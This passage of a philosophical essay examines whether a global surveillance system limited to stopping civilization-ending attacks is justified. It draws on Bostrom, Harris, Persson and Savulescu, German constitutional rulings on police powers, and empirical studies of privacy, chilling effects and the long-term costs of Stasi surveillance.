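Harris's other views make it harder for him to accept letting catastrophes happen. In the paper that introduced the freedom to fall, he recalls that his book *Violence and Responsibility* was about people's responsibility for harms they could have prevented. He writes admiringly of the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and complains that people die every day because research is put off. By this reasoning, a government that chose not to stop a man from releasing a disease would share responsibility for the deaths. Harris could say that preventing disease is different because a virus has no freedom to lose, but then he would have to explain why the attacker's freedom to succeed is worth more than lives that Harris would save from a natural epidemic without hesitation.

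In *Voluntary Moral Enhancement and the Survival-at-Any-Cost Bias* (2014), Vojin Rakić argues that Persson and Savulescu's earlier proposal to make moral enhancement compulsory gives too much weight to survival. He argues that people without free will would have lost a central part of what makes them human, so preserving the species this way would not preserve everything worth saving. He would make moral enhancement voluntary.

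Rakić's alternative would do little against a Type-1 vulnerability, since the people who most needed the treatment would be the least likely to volunteer. But his criticism is a useful test of premise 4, because someone can want civilization to survive and still think some things are too much to give up for it. A system that stops only catastrophes doesn't take away anyone's free will, so it avoids the loss that concerns him. If people lost only the ability to kill a billion others, hardly anyone would think that was too much to give up.

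Premise 4 supports stopping much more than catastrophes. The United Nations counted about 458,000 intentional homicides in 2021, and at that rate murderers would kill some 46 million people in a century. The panopticon's cameras would record the preparations for many of these killings, but under a catastrophe-only limit, officers who saw a man loading a gun to shoot his wife could not use the system to stop him. If Persson and Savulescu are right that the freedom to commit such a crime has almost no value, the wife's life outweighs her husband's freedom to murder her, even without another 1.2 billion lives at stake.

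A supporter of the catastrophe-only limit therefore needs some other reason for not preventing murder. They could argue that mistakes would be far more common if the system looked for every kind of violence, or that governments would abuse such a broad power. Both are sensible reasons, but neither depends on the value of being able to do wrong. The limit makes more sense as a precaution against the people who run the system than as a way to preserve anyone's freedom to kill.

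### How much of Harris's objection is left?

The limit deals well with Harris's concerns about virtue and moral learning. People could still lie, cheat, break promises and betray their friends, so they could still deserve credit for choosing not to. They could also learn from much worse mistakes than the God Machine would allow, and it is hard to think of a moral lesson that people could learn only by devastating civilization.

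Harris's claim that autonomy requires the possibility of falling is harder to assess, because it could mean that people must be able to commit some serious wrongs or that they must be able to commit all of them. On the weaker reading, limiting prevention to catastrophes answers him completely. On the stronger reading, almost nobody alive today is fully autonomous, since almost nobody could kill a billion people, but Harris doesn't think that this inability makes them less than autonomous.

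Suppose someone discovers next year how to make a doomsday weapon from kitchen ingredients, and an interception system is ready. Today, ordinary people can't destroy civilization because they don't know how. After the discovery, they would know how, but officers would stop them. They could still do everything they can do now. The system would keep them from gaining a new power to do wrong, not take away one they had always had. If people are free enough today without this power, it is difficult to see why they would need it to be free next year.

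One answer is that it matters who or what prevents an act. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin observed that a man who can't jump more than ten feet into the air is not unfree in the political sense, because no other person is preventing him. Someone stopped by a police officer is unfree in that sense. This distinction can't rescue Harris's claim about virtue. If people deserve no credit for avoiding what is impossible, it makes no difference whether the laws of physics or the police have made it impossible. But the distinction may matter to autonomy. Someone who lived before aircraft had no complaint about being unable to fly to Rome, but someone whose government has secretly cancelled her passport can object that other people have taken charge of part of her life.

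Harris makes a similar complaint about the God Machine, which he compares to selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that he exaggerates, since the machine restricts people only slightly and laws restrict them too. Harris answers that the machine can't count as a moral enhancement to whatever extent it restricts people. He may be right, but this doesn't count against surveillance that stops only catastrophes, which is meant to protect the victims of an attack rather than to improve the attacker.

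Harris could still hold that it is always wrong to make any kind of wrongdoing impossible. Blocking a single crime instead of all serious crimes would still violate this principle, just as stealing only a penny is still wrong to someone who believes that all theft is wrong. Harris's preference for freedom over survival suggests that he might hold such a view.

Anyone who held the categorical claim consistently would also have to object to the guards at plutonium stores, whose job is to make certain crimes impossible. Harris's praise for the passenger on Flight 253 suggests that he doesn't believe every attacker must have a chance of success. The argument doesn't refute the categorical claim, but that claim is much less plausible than Harris's other claims.

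Harris's objection also doesn't apply to catastrophes that people cause by mistake. He agrees with Martin Rees that incompetent people may be as dangerous as wicked ones, and Rees warned that a global village would have its "global village idiots". A technician about to release a lethal virus by mistake isn't exercising a freedom to do wrong, and he would be grateful to anyone who stopped him. A rule that covered only deliberate attempts would exclude this case, although Harris's defence of freedom doesn't require it to.

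### The watching has no such limit

Together, the four premises make a good case for stopping someone who is about to devastate civilization. The conclusion, however, is about a whole system, which mostly watches people. Limiting the system to catastrophes restricts what officers may stop, but it doesn't reduce what the cameras record, because the software has to observe a woman making soup in her kitchen to establish that she isn't making a weapon.

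None of the premises justifies global surveillance. Nobody has a right to commit mass murder, but that is no reason to film people who are doing something else. The rarity of catastrophic acts doesn't help either, because it means that nearly everything the system records is innocent. Raising the threshold for intervention from murder to the death of a billion people would leave people free to commit millions more crimes, but it would not reduce the filming.

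Persson and Savulescu address surveillance in their defence of the God Machine, which reads everyone's thoughts. They point out that an all-knowing God would do the same, and that billions of people believe in such a God without complaining about their privacy. They suggest that there may be no right to privacy. But believers also think God is perfectly good, as Persson and Savulescu acknowledge, and nobody thinks this about the staff of a monitoring station.

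Counting the surveillance itself also changes the calculation in premise 4. If the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the deaths of 1.2 billion people over the next century, it would save 1.2 million lives on average. With a constant population of eight billion, people would spend a total of 800 billion years under surveillance, or about 670,000 years for each life saved. If the chance of preventing the catastrophe were 1 in 10, the figure would fall to about 6,700 years. Whether that is justified depends on how bad a year of being watched is for someone who was never going to hurt anybody.

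## Which ordinary acts would have to be stopped too?

Limiting the system to catastrophes determines which outcomes officers may prevent, but not when they may step in. Releasing a disease might take no longer than opening a container. An officer who waited until then would see the crime clearly, but too late to stop it. The system therefore has to act on something the plotter does earlier. Most of these earlier acts are legal, such as reading, buying equipment, experimenting and meeting people who know more than he does.

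How much earlier police must act depends on how long they need to reach the plotter and how soon he can cause harm after his first step with no innocent explanation. Suppose they can get a drone to him in four minutes. If the weapon needs another hour of work after that step, they can wait for the step and still have 56 minutes to spare. If it needs only one more minute, they have to send the drone at least three minutes before the step, while he is still doing something an innocent person might do. The system then has to stop everyone else who does the same thing.

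With a faster response, fewer ordinary acts would have to be stopped. A tag that could stun its wearer would cut the delay to seconds, but everyone on Earth would then be wearing a weapon controlled by a stranger.

### When the forbidden zone spreads

Bostrom's three tests of feasibility (time, visibility and how closely the preparations resemble legal conduct) also show how much of ordinary life a government would have to forbid.

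Real nuclear weapons do well on all three. Making the material is slow and conspicuous, and hardly any private person has another use for it. A state can ban private possession without most people noticing.

With easy nukes, the answer depends mainly on how long the weapon takes to assemble. If arranging the glass, metal and battery took an afternoon and the arrangement had no other use, a government could ban the arrangement and still allow windows and torches. If it took ten seconds, the government would have to stop people from having the three things within reach of one another, and every car contains all three.

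An engineered disease could take months to make, which gives officers plenty of time to intervene, but it does badly on the other two tests. A camera can film a woman moving clear liquid between tubes without showing what the liquid contains. Someone developing a vaccine may also do much the same work as someone making a weapon, and the extra time doesn't help officers if no step looks different from research.

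Constant recording would make some plotters easier to tell apart from innocent people. If a man has spent a year telling his friends that humanity should die, the microphones will have picked it up, and his order for laboratory equipment will look more suspicious than the same order from his neighbour. Recording would do much less against a plotter who works alone and says nothing.

### Three people, four steps

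Imagine a plotter who wants to start a pandemic, a doctoral student who studies epidemics, and a novelist who is writing a thriller about one. All three read published research on past outbreaks, buy second-hand laboratory equipment, and practise basic techniques on a harmless microbe, the novelist because he wants his scenes to be accurate. Each then meets a virologist and asks why some outbreaks are so much worse than others. Their actions differ only after that, when the student writes her thesis, the novelist writes his book, and the plotter tries to get hold of something dangerous.

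The table uses invented numbers to show how suspicion might grow. It assumes that all 8,000 members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual take all four steps, and that fewer innocent people take each successive step.

| Steps taken so far | Innocent people | Chance that a given person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reading and buying | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reading, buying and experimenting | 2 million | 1 in 250 |
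| All four | 400,000 | 1 in 51 |

There is no good reason to intervene at the first step, when people are only reading the research. The research is public, and intervening would mean that 80 million people had to account for what they read.

Once all three have bought equipment, an officer might reasonably ask them what it is for. The student names her supervisor, who confirms her story. The novelist offers some draft chapters. The plotter may also say that he is writing a novel, and he could have written a few chapters in case anybody asked. Questions are a mild measure, but they favour people with an institution behind them, so the plotter could do even better by enrolling for a doctorate.

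Blocking leaves all three free but keeps them from continuing, for instance by preventing anyone without a licence from experimenting. This might well stop the plotter. The student would probably get her licence, perhaps after losing some months or changing her topic. The novelist probably wouldn't, since a government has little reason to license laboratory work for a thriller. He would lose part of his book, which is trivial beside a billion deaths. But under the table's assumptions, two million innocent people would face the same block, and some of them might otherwise have discovered something useful.

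Arrest at the fourth step is much harder to defend. Someone who has taken all four steps has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2 per cent, of being a plotter. The 1 per cent rule that Bostrom imagines for preventive imprisonment would therefore send all three to prison, along with everyone else who had taken the four steps. That is 50 innocent people for each plotter, half the ratio he expects a frightened public to support. The student and the novelist would be imprisoned for a combination of lawful acts. If only 80 plotters got this far, the chance would fall to about 1 in 5,000, and the rule would leave everyone free, including the plotter.

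Force should begin at the fifth step, trying to obtain a dangerous pathogen illegally, because neither the student nor the novelist does that. If officers can see that step and the weapon still needs weeks of work, they can only ask questions before it and make an arrest after it. If they can't see it, or if the harm follows within minutes, they must either arrest people at the fourth step or let some plotters succeed.

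Police have made mistakes of this kind with far less information than the Panopticon would have. In 2004 the American artist Steve Kurtz called emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. The police noticed laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures, which he used in art about biotechnology, and federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008. Also in 2008, British police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student in Nottingham who had downloaded an al-Qaeda manual from a US government website for his research. They held him for about a week, released him without charge, and later paid him £20,000.

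### Preparation and attempt

Criminal law traditionally did not punish preparation. In England, a person is guilty of an attempt only after doing something "more than merely preparatory" to the crime. In 1991, the Court of Appeal quashed a man's conviction for attempted robbery because he had never entered the post office he was accused of trying to rob. Police had arrested him about a yard from its door, carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note. This rule gives people a chance to turn back, and courts don't have to guess what they would have done. But it would be useless against a weapon that kills a billion people as soon as the attempt begins.

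Legislators have extended the criminal law to cover preparing for terrorism. Under section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, anyone who intends to commit an act of terrorism and does anything to prepare for it can be imprisoned for life. Germany made it an offence in 2009 to prepare serious violence against the state, and in 2014 its highest criminal court ruled that the accused must already have firmly decided to carry out the violence.

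In principle, these offences distinguish the plotter from the student and the novelist. If his planned attack counts as terrorism, he commits a crime by buying the equipment, while they do not. They differ only in what they intend, which a camera can't record. Prosecutors usually prove intention from messages, recordings and confessions, after an arrest and before a court that can acquit. Software that has to raise an alarm beforehand can use only the purchase and whatever the plotter has already revealed.

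Another British offence, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, does not require prosecutors to prove a terrorist purpose, though the accused can plead a reasonable excuse. This offence is closer to what a surveillance system can observe, so it puts the student and the novelist at much greater risk of having to explain themselves to the police.

### Gravity and concreteness

The same problem arises in rules on police powers, but at an earlier stage, before anyone is charged, when the police only want to search or watch. Germany's constitutional judges have spent two decades working out how much the police must know first. Their test considers how grave the threatened harm is and how concrete the danger is, meaning how far specific facts, not just general fears, point to it.

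The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) concerned a search for "sleepers", terrorists living quietly in Germany after the attacks of September 2001. In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia alone, police collected about 5.2 million records from universities and public registers. They looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and were born in, or citizens of, certain mainly Muslim countries. This left 11,004 people in that state. The national database held about 32,000 people, whom the federal police compared with lists such as holders of pilot's licences. By the time of the ruling, the search had identified no sleepers. A Moroccan student at Duisburg University brought the case.

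The judges noted that sleepers behave inconspicuously, so the search had made conformity a reason to look at someone. They held that the police may run such a search only if facts indicate a specific danger to something as important as life or the security of the state. A general threat of terrorism isn't enough. But they didn't require the harm to be imminent, because a search that started so late would usually fail. The Panopticon has to act before the last moment for the same reason.

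Two years later the judges applied the test to secret searches of computers. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008) permits them only where facts indicate a specific danger to an exceptionally significant interest, such as life, limb or liberty. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, one flaw in the state law under review was that it allowed large-scale intelligence-gathering before any concrete danger existed. The judges did allow a search even when harm was not yet likely in the near future, if facts already pointed to a threat from particular people. In 2016 they gave the example of someone who arrives in Germany from a terrorist training camp abroad. Such a person may not have chosen a target or date, but having been at the camp distinguishes him from students and novelists.

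The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) is the ruling on software most like the Panopticon's. Police in the state of Hesse were using a program from the company Palantir to search for connections across separate databases in about 14,000 cases a year. Of these, 12,000 were precautionary and 2,000 were meant to avert a danger. The judges ruled that a seriously intrusive analysis requires at least an "identifiable danger" to a particularly weighty interest. Legislators may drop this requirement only if they restrict the data and methods so tightly that the analysis becomes much less intrusive. The judges found that Hesse's provision for precautionary use met neither condition.

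The virologist who met all three people has some protection too. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), police may use intrusive secret methods on a suspect's contacts only if they could lawfully use comparable methods on the suspect. In June 2025 the court applied the other half of the test, gravity, and struck down the use of spyware to read messages when investigating crimes that carry at most three years in prison.

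How early the police may act is still in dispute. Rath (2026), in *Ausweitung der Polizeibefugnisse*, reported in July that the court was considering Bavaria's police law, the strictest in Germany, and whether police may act on an "impending danger", which is an earlier stage than a specific danger. The GFF, a civil liberties group, said its challenges to data analysis in Bavaria and to Hesse's revised law were also pending.

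These rulings have slowed the spread of such tools but not stopped it. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) notes that the judges asked for changes in 2023 rather than rejecting the tool, as they had in almost three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies' information powers. Many new state and federal laws followed. According to a Bundestag paper, the federal government proposed further powers in April 2026 for automated analysis, for matching faces and other biometric data against the internet, and for training AI on personal data.

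### A vast harm and a tiny chance

The judges accept that a graver harm can justify acting on a lower probability. Without a limit, this principle would abolish the requirement of concreteness. Suppose the police may search a flat if there is a 10 per cent chance that the tenant will kill someone. The expected harm is a tenth of a death. If the tenant might kill 1.2 billion people, a chance of 1 in 12 billion gives the same expected harm. On Bostrom's estimate, a person picked at random has a 1 in a million chance of belonging to the apocalyptic residual, which is 12,000 times that threshold. Even if only one in a thousand of those people could carry out the attack, everyone on Earth would still be at 12 times the threshold. The police could then search any home without knowing anything about who lived there.

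Justice Evelyn Haas, who dissented in 2006, favoured a sliding scale of this kind. She argued that data searches would be useless if the police had to wait for a danger to become present, and that security strengthens freedom, including the freedom of the people whose records the police compare. But she thought the intrusion was minor, because the authorities already held the data, the comparison took seconds, and people remained in effect anonymous until the police had narrowed the list to fewer than a hundred. She contrasted this with continuous surveillance of private communications, so her dissent gives little support to making everybody wear a camera around their neck.

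The majority wrote that "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with", however weighty the threatened interest. One of their reasons doesn't depend on weighing harms. The law let the police request whatever data were "necessary", and the police can't determine what is necessary without a specific danger in mind. If the danger is a van bomb in Cologne, records of van hire are relevant and library loans probably aren't. If it is the general possibility that somebody will start a pandemic, nothing that the student or the novelist does is clearly irrelevant.

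An absolute floor is hard to defend when the stakes are high enough. The judges had attacks like those of 2001 in mind, not a billion deaths. If somebody had published instructions that let anyone kill on that scale, a government would be reckless to wait for facts about a particular plot. But the floor may be less rigid than it looks, because the judges also recognised a "permanent danger", in which harm is sufficiently likely over a long period and could come at any time. A finding of permanent danger must also rest on specific facts, and published instructions that demonstrably worked would be such a fact. A search could then be lawful even if the police suspected nobody in particular.

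Bostrom wants the capacity ready before anyone invents the weapon, when there is only the hypothesis that somebody might. The concreteness test is therefore hardest to meet at the time when he thinks governments should act. The 2006 ruling also forbids the state to compile comprehensive profiles of its citizens' personalities, and it is hard to see how a system that recorded everything they said and did could avoid doing so. A court that followed the ruling might approve a search of everyone who had bought one unusual item, but it would be very unlikely to approve the Panopticon.

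### What 99 per cent of people condemn

Bostrom would limit the power to acts that more than 99 per cent of people, or in a later wording "a very large supermajority", strongly condemn. Starting a pandemic on purpose easily meets either condition, but reading about pandemics or buying a centrifuge doesn't. An act can't meet the 99 per cent condition if more than 1 per cent of people do it without regret.

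A defender could say that the condition applies to the whole plan, and nearly everyone condemns buying equipment in order to kill a billion people. But officers who have to act before the buyer's purpose is clear can only enforce a rule about the equipment.

The defender might instead ask whether 99 per cent of people would support the rule, but that is a much weaker safeguard than asking whether they condemn the act. After a disaster, 99 per cent might support a ban without condemning what it forbids. Most air passengers accept that they can't take a penknife on board, although they see nothing wrong with owning one. People also readily support bans on things they never do. UNESCO counted about nine million researchers in all fields in 2018, roughly 0.1 per cent of humanity, so 99 per cent of people could support a ban on most laboratory biology even if every biologist opposed it.

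Bostrom adds that a very large supermajority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should share the disapproval. This would give some protection to a pharmaceutical company, which has lawyers and the attention of ministers, but almost none to the novelist.

Elsewhere Bostrom describes the target of preventive policing as any action that is "highly illegal". This doesn't limit which preparatory steps a government may include, because a legislature can pass a law making a step highly illegal, such as owning a pane of glass in the world of easy nukes.

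## What does constant observation cost people who plan no harm?

Even if the High-tech Panopticon worked perfectly and never stopped anyone innocent, everyone would still wear a camera and a microphone for life. People who planned no harm would lose some of their privacy. They might also become more careful about what they read and say, and they might come to behave well partly because they are being watched.

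### What counts as losing privacy

If a woman phones her sister from the kitchen to say she is thinking of leaving her husband, the tag around her neck records the call. The software flags nothing, and no officer ever hears it. Whether she has lost any privacy depends on what privacy is.

Alan Westin defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent information about them reaches others. By this definition, the woman loses her privacy as soon as the tag uploads the call, because she no longer controls where the recording goes.

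In *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), James Rachels connected privacy with intimacy, arguing that people keep up different kinds of relationship partly by letting different people know different things. The woman tells her sister, but not her employer, about her marriage, and this is part of what makes the sisters close. If only software hears the call, her sister still knows what others don't, but that would change if the officer who reviewed the feed happened to be her neighbour. Bostrom's system would blur intimate parts of her body, but he doesn't mention muting what she says about her husband.

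Other philosophers emphasise freedom from judgement. Stanley Benn argued in 1971 that a person who knows someone is watching becomes aware of herself as something seen through another's eyes. The woman might soften what she says about her husband in case anyone plays it back. This harm depends on what she believes, so she would suffer it even if her tag had secretly stopped working.

### Does it matter that only a machine is listening?

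The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a machine can't invade privacy just by collecting and sorting data, because a computer isn't sentient. He thought the sorting even protects privacy, since it keeps people from seeing most of the data. The philosopher Kevin Macnish (2018) supports a similar view by imagining that he leaves his diary in a café and returns to find that a stranger has had it but hasn't opened it. He lost control of the diary for half an hour, but he kept his privacy because the stranger learned nothing about him.

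If the Panopticon's software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people a year, more than nine in ten would reach the age of 80 without their own tag ever bringing them to an officer's attention. But tags also film whoever is nearby. If each feed that an officer reviewed showed three other people, officers would see about 27 per cent of people at some point in 80 years. Officers would miss fewer plotters if they questioned 10 per cent of humanity every year, but the average person would then come to their attention eight times in 80 years. Bostrom's panels of 100 citizens would be even worse for privacy, because 100 strangers would watch each person flagged. If the software flagged eight million innocent people a year, strangers would watch innocent people 800 million times a year.

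Some defend mass surveillance on the grounds that machines, not people, do the watching. Bruce Schneier responds in *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014) by comparing a computer with a dog. Few people mind undressing in front of a dog, because it won't remember the details or tell anyone. But a computer can store what it records, and its owner can decide later to look. The Panopticon would have to store a lot, because it could catch someone who plots slowly only by connecting, for example, this month's purchase with last year's remarks. Bostrom doesn't say how long it would keep the recordings.

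AI can also do more than the programs Posner had in mind, which searched for names, addresses and telephone numbers. The models of 2026 can answer questions about footage in ordinary words, so an official could ask which women in a street were thinking of leaving their husbands. Macnish is right that a woman's secret is still a secret until somebody asks, but she now depends on everyone with access choosing not to.

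### Would God violate a right to privacy?

Persson and Savulescu's doubts about a right to privacy would apply to the tag as much as to the God Machine. If people have such a right, an all-knowing God violates it, because he can't help knowing their thoughts. A God who violated people's rights would not be perfectly good, so anyone who believes that God is both all-knowing and perfectly good has to give up the right. Persson and Savulescu say that the complaint that God violates people's privacy is "never heard".

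Some people have objected to being watched by God. In the Bible, Job calls God a watcher of humankind and asks when he will look away. Jean-Paul Sartre recalls in *The Words* (1964) that as a boy he burned a small rug while playing with matches, and was covering up the damage when he felt God watching him. He flew into a rage at God's indiscretion and swore, and he says God never looked at him again. Margaret Falls-Corbitt and Michael McLain suggest in *God and Privacy* (1992) that a God who respected people might choose not to know some of their thoughts.

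A believer who shares Swinburne's view of a creator's special rights could also hold that people have a right to privacy against one another but not against God. Someone who doesn't believe in God doesn't face the dilemma.

Persson and Savulescu consider the objection that people can trust God but not a machine. They reply that a God who lets people torture children is not obviously trustworthy, and that the God Machine might turn out to be more reliable. This is a fair defense of an imaginary computer, but it doesn't extend to the Panopticon, which would employ hundreds of thousands of human officers.

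Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, it does not follow that the state may make people wear tags. In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the right to privacy is a collection of other rights, many of them over property and one's own body. A neighbour who uses an X-ray device to look at a picture in a man's safe violates the man's rights as the picture's owner. On this view, the woman in the kitchen can object, without appealing to a separate right to privacy, that the state has hung a device around her neck and won't let her take it off.

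### What people stopped reading

Bostrom himself warns that people who think everything they do is "on the record" might become guarded and "blandly conventional", avoiding saying anything that could attract an outraged mob or damage their careers. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid something lawful because they think they are being watched.

The best-known measurement concerns June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's internet surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, choosing the articles from a government list of terrorism-related keywords such as "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment". Monthly views fell at once by about 995,000, or roughly a third of the total for May. The immediate fall was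 24 per cent without the article on Hamas, which had two huge peaks in views because of wars in Gaza. Monthly views of the other 47 articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013, and afterwards they shrank by 26,000 a month.

The effect of surveillance was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Overall views of English Wikipedia fell by about 15 per cent in the same month, which leaves a fall of roughly 10 percentage points that Snowden's revelations could explain. There was no true control group, since anyone might have heard the news. Penney used other sets of articles for comparison, and the results depended on the method. In one analysis, views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent and views of articles about security agencies by 19 per cent. After a statistical correction, the falls were 25 and 7 per cent respectively. Views of articles on infrastructure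 fell by only 2 per cent, which is better evidence that the subject mattered.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. The later decline appears only if the Hamas article is left out. That article had 1.2 million views in July 2014, more than during the earlier war, which came before the revelations, so people who badly wanted to know something still looked it up. Penney mentions a study by Sören Preibusch of Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities. The study found that people changed their habits after the revelations, but the change soon faded.

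Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He reads this as a sign that surveillance would deter people, but 2.62 is below the midpoint of 3.

Even so, the finding is uncomfortably relevant to one kind of reading under a catastrophe-only system. Tracking who reads about pandemics would help such a system find people who want to start one. A student of epidemics would know this and might choose a subject less likely to attract suspicion. The study gives much less reason to expect that people would stop reading about unrelated subjects such as divorce or tax.

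### What the Stasi left behind

People in communist East Germany lived under a much harsher system of surveillance for decades. In the 1980s about 1 per cent of the population were secret informers for the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tests whether places with more informers were still worse off after German reunification in 1990. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. But each Stasi district office decided how heavily to spy, while the central government in East Berlin made nearly all other policy. The economists therefore compared counties on either side of district borders. They also predicted each county's informer density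 from the density in the rest of its district, to remove the influence of local conditions.

A one standard deviation increase in the density of informers (more than a third of the average density) lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations and monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in the more heavily watched places were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, which fits the idea that distrust helped cause them.

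The border comparison is a strong design, but it can't separate the effects of being watched from those of being punished. District offices that recruited more informers may also have been quicker to arrest people. The economists got similar results when they used political arrests as their measure of surveillance, which suggests the two went together. They also compared more spying with less, because no part of East Germany was free of it.

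A system that acted only on catastrophes would not jail people for criticising the government, so a lot of the fear would have no basis. East Germans also had to wonder which of their friends had chosen to inform on them. In the Panopticon, friends would film each other without choosing to, because everyone carries a camera. If the woman in the kitchen visited her sister instead of phoning, both their tags would record the conversation.

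### Recent experiments

Newer studies have tested self-censorship by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a news article 19 times over six weeks. Each time, a participant had a 70 per cent chance of getting a version that mentioned the tracking of personal data. For example, one version of an article described a new abortion ban in some American states, while the other described women deleting their period-tracking apps because they feared how the data might be used under the ban.

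After reading articles about tracking, participants were less comfortable sharing opinions on the topic online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable searching for information about it fell by 13 per cent, and their odds of being comfortable disclosing something about themselves fell by 23 per cent. These effects on comfort are small, and Festic and colleagues mostly did not observe what people later did. The articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions, so they may have worked partly by making the topics themselves seem dangerous. People who happened to receive more of the articles were less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information.

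Reminding people of surveillance they already live with is very different from making them wear a camera. The Swiss participants went back to their lives after each article, whereas someone wearing a tag would have a constant reminder. The tag might affect her far more, or she might stop noticing it.

People may object more to being monitored by an algorithm than by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* reports four experiments. In the first, 107 people recalled being monitored, and those who recalled an algorithm reported feeling less autonomous and resisting more than those who recalled a person. In a laboratory study of 157 people, those monitored by an algorithm criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In the last experiment, with 814 people, the difference shrank when the monitoring was presented as a way to help people improve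 instead of a way to evaluate them. Software that looked only for catastrophes would not evaluate anyone's work, so it might meet less resistance, but these results give no reason to expect that people would relax because no human was watching.

### Would anyone believe in the limit?

Limiting a surveillance system to detecting catastrophic acts can reduce self-censorship only if people believe the limit is real, and they can see the camera much more easily than they can tell what the software ignores.

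Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. He told some that the government could access information about their online activity, and others that encryption protected their answers. The warning raised the share who refused to answer political questions by 3.3 percentage points, from about 30 per cent, but had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week. The reassurance had no measurable effect.

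This weakens the hope that a government could calm people by announcing a limit. But Karpa points out that his reassurance may have been a weaker message than his warning. Kazakhstan also has a record of blocking websites and jailing critics, so its people have good reason to doubt promises of privacy. Such promises might work better in a country with independent courts. The warning had an effect of 6.1 points on people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 on everyone else. If this holds elsewhere, the people who know most about surveillance would become the most careful.

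A law that stated the limit might not be enough either. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models self-censorship as a response to how closely an authority watches, how much it tolerates and how severely it punishes. It cites evidence that personal legal threats and the certainty of government surveillance silenced people more than laws about what the authorities would tolerate. The Panopticon would combine almost total surveillance with almost total tolerance, and the evidence suggests that people would respond more to the surveillance.

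Larry Ellison of Oracle has said, "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." Penney and Schneier's essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes this as evidence that chilling effects are often the purpose of AI surveillance. According to the essay, the US Department of Homeland Security already uses such tools to track protesters and journalists as well as immigrants. The essay doesn't measure any effect, but people who have experienced such tracking would have reason to doubt that a new system would ignore their politics.

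Experience could eventually persuade people that the limit was real. The most convincing proof would be crimes that the system had obviously recorded and done nothing about. If burglars went unpunished for 20 years even though their own tags had filmed every burglary, people would learn that they could speak freely.

### Conscience under a camera

Westacott, in *Does Surveillance Make Us Morally Better?* (2010), imagines that God installed a security camera in the Garden of Eden. Eve reaches for the forbidden fruit, notices the camera and changes her mind. She still has free will, and humanity never falls. Westacott suggests that God didn't install a camera because he wanted her to obey for the right reason. Immanuel Kant similarly held that an action has moral worth only if someone does it because it is right. Someone who leaves the fruit alone only for fear of being caught would take it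 if the camera stopped working.

Harris worried about people who can't do wrong, whereas Westacott worries about people who can but have a selfish reason not to. Limiting the system to preventing catastrophes seems to address Westacott's worry too, because the system would not punish lying or theft and so would give people no new selfish reason to be honest.

But suppose that a man wearing a tag finds a wallet full of cash in an empty street. The tag films what he does with it, which nobody would otherwise ever know. If he suspects that the police could get the film, or just hates the idea of an officer seeing him pocket the money, he has a new reason to hand the wallet in. He may not be sure himself whether he did so because he was honest or because he was nervous. The limit leaves him free to steal, as Harris would want, but it doesn't restore the privacy in which he could have been honest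 for honesty's sake.

It is uncertain how strongly people react to being seen when nobody will punish them. The New World's *Everyday philosophy* mentions a finding that a picture of a human eye on an office honesty box made people more likely to pay for their coffee. A picture can't report anyone, so if the effect were general, even a limit that everybody believed in would not remove it. But in 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments and found that fake watchers did not make people more generous. This suggests that a believable limit would protect people's motives fairly well.

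People can also have a selfish reason to do right and still do it for other reasons. Most people know that murder leads to prison, but that isn't why they don't murder their friends. If a woman who returns a wallet on camera would have returned it anyway, the camera makes no difference to her decision, and she deserves as much credit as she would without it. But she loses the chance to prove to other people, and perhaps to herself, that she would have returned it unobserved.

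That chance matters most to children. Westacott recalls how, in *The Prelude*, the young William Wordsworth takes a rowing boat one evening without permission. Nobody catches him, but he becomes aware that his choices have a moral side. Westacott thinks that children need to struggle with temptation, and even to find out what it's like to break a rule and get away with it. A boy with a tag could still take the boat, because the system would not stop him, but he could never be certain that he had got away with it.

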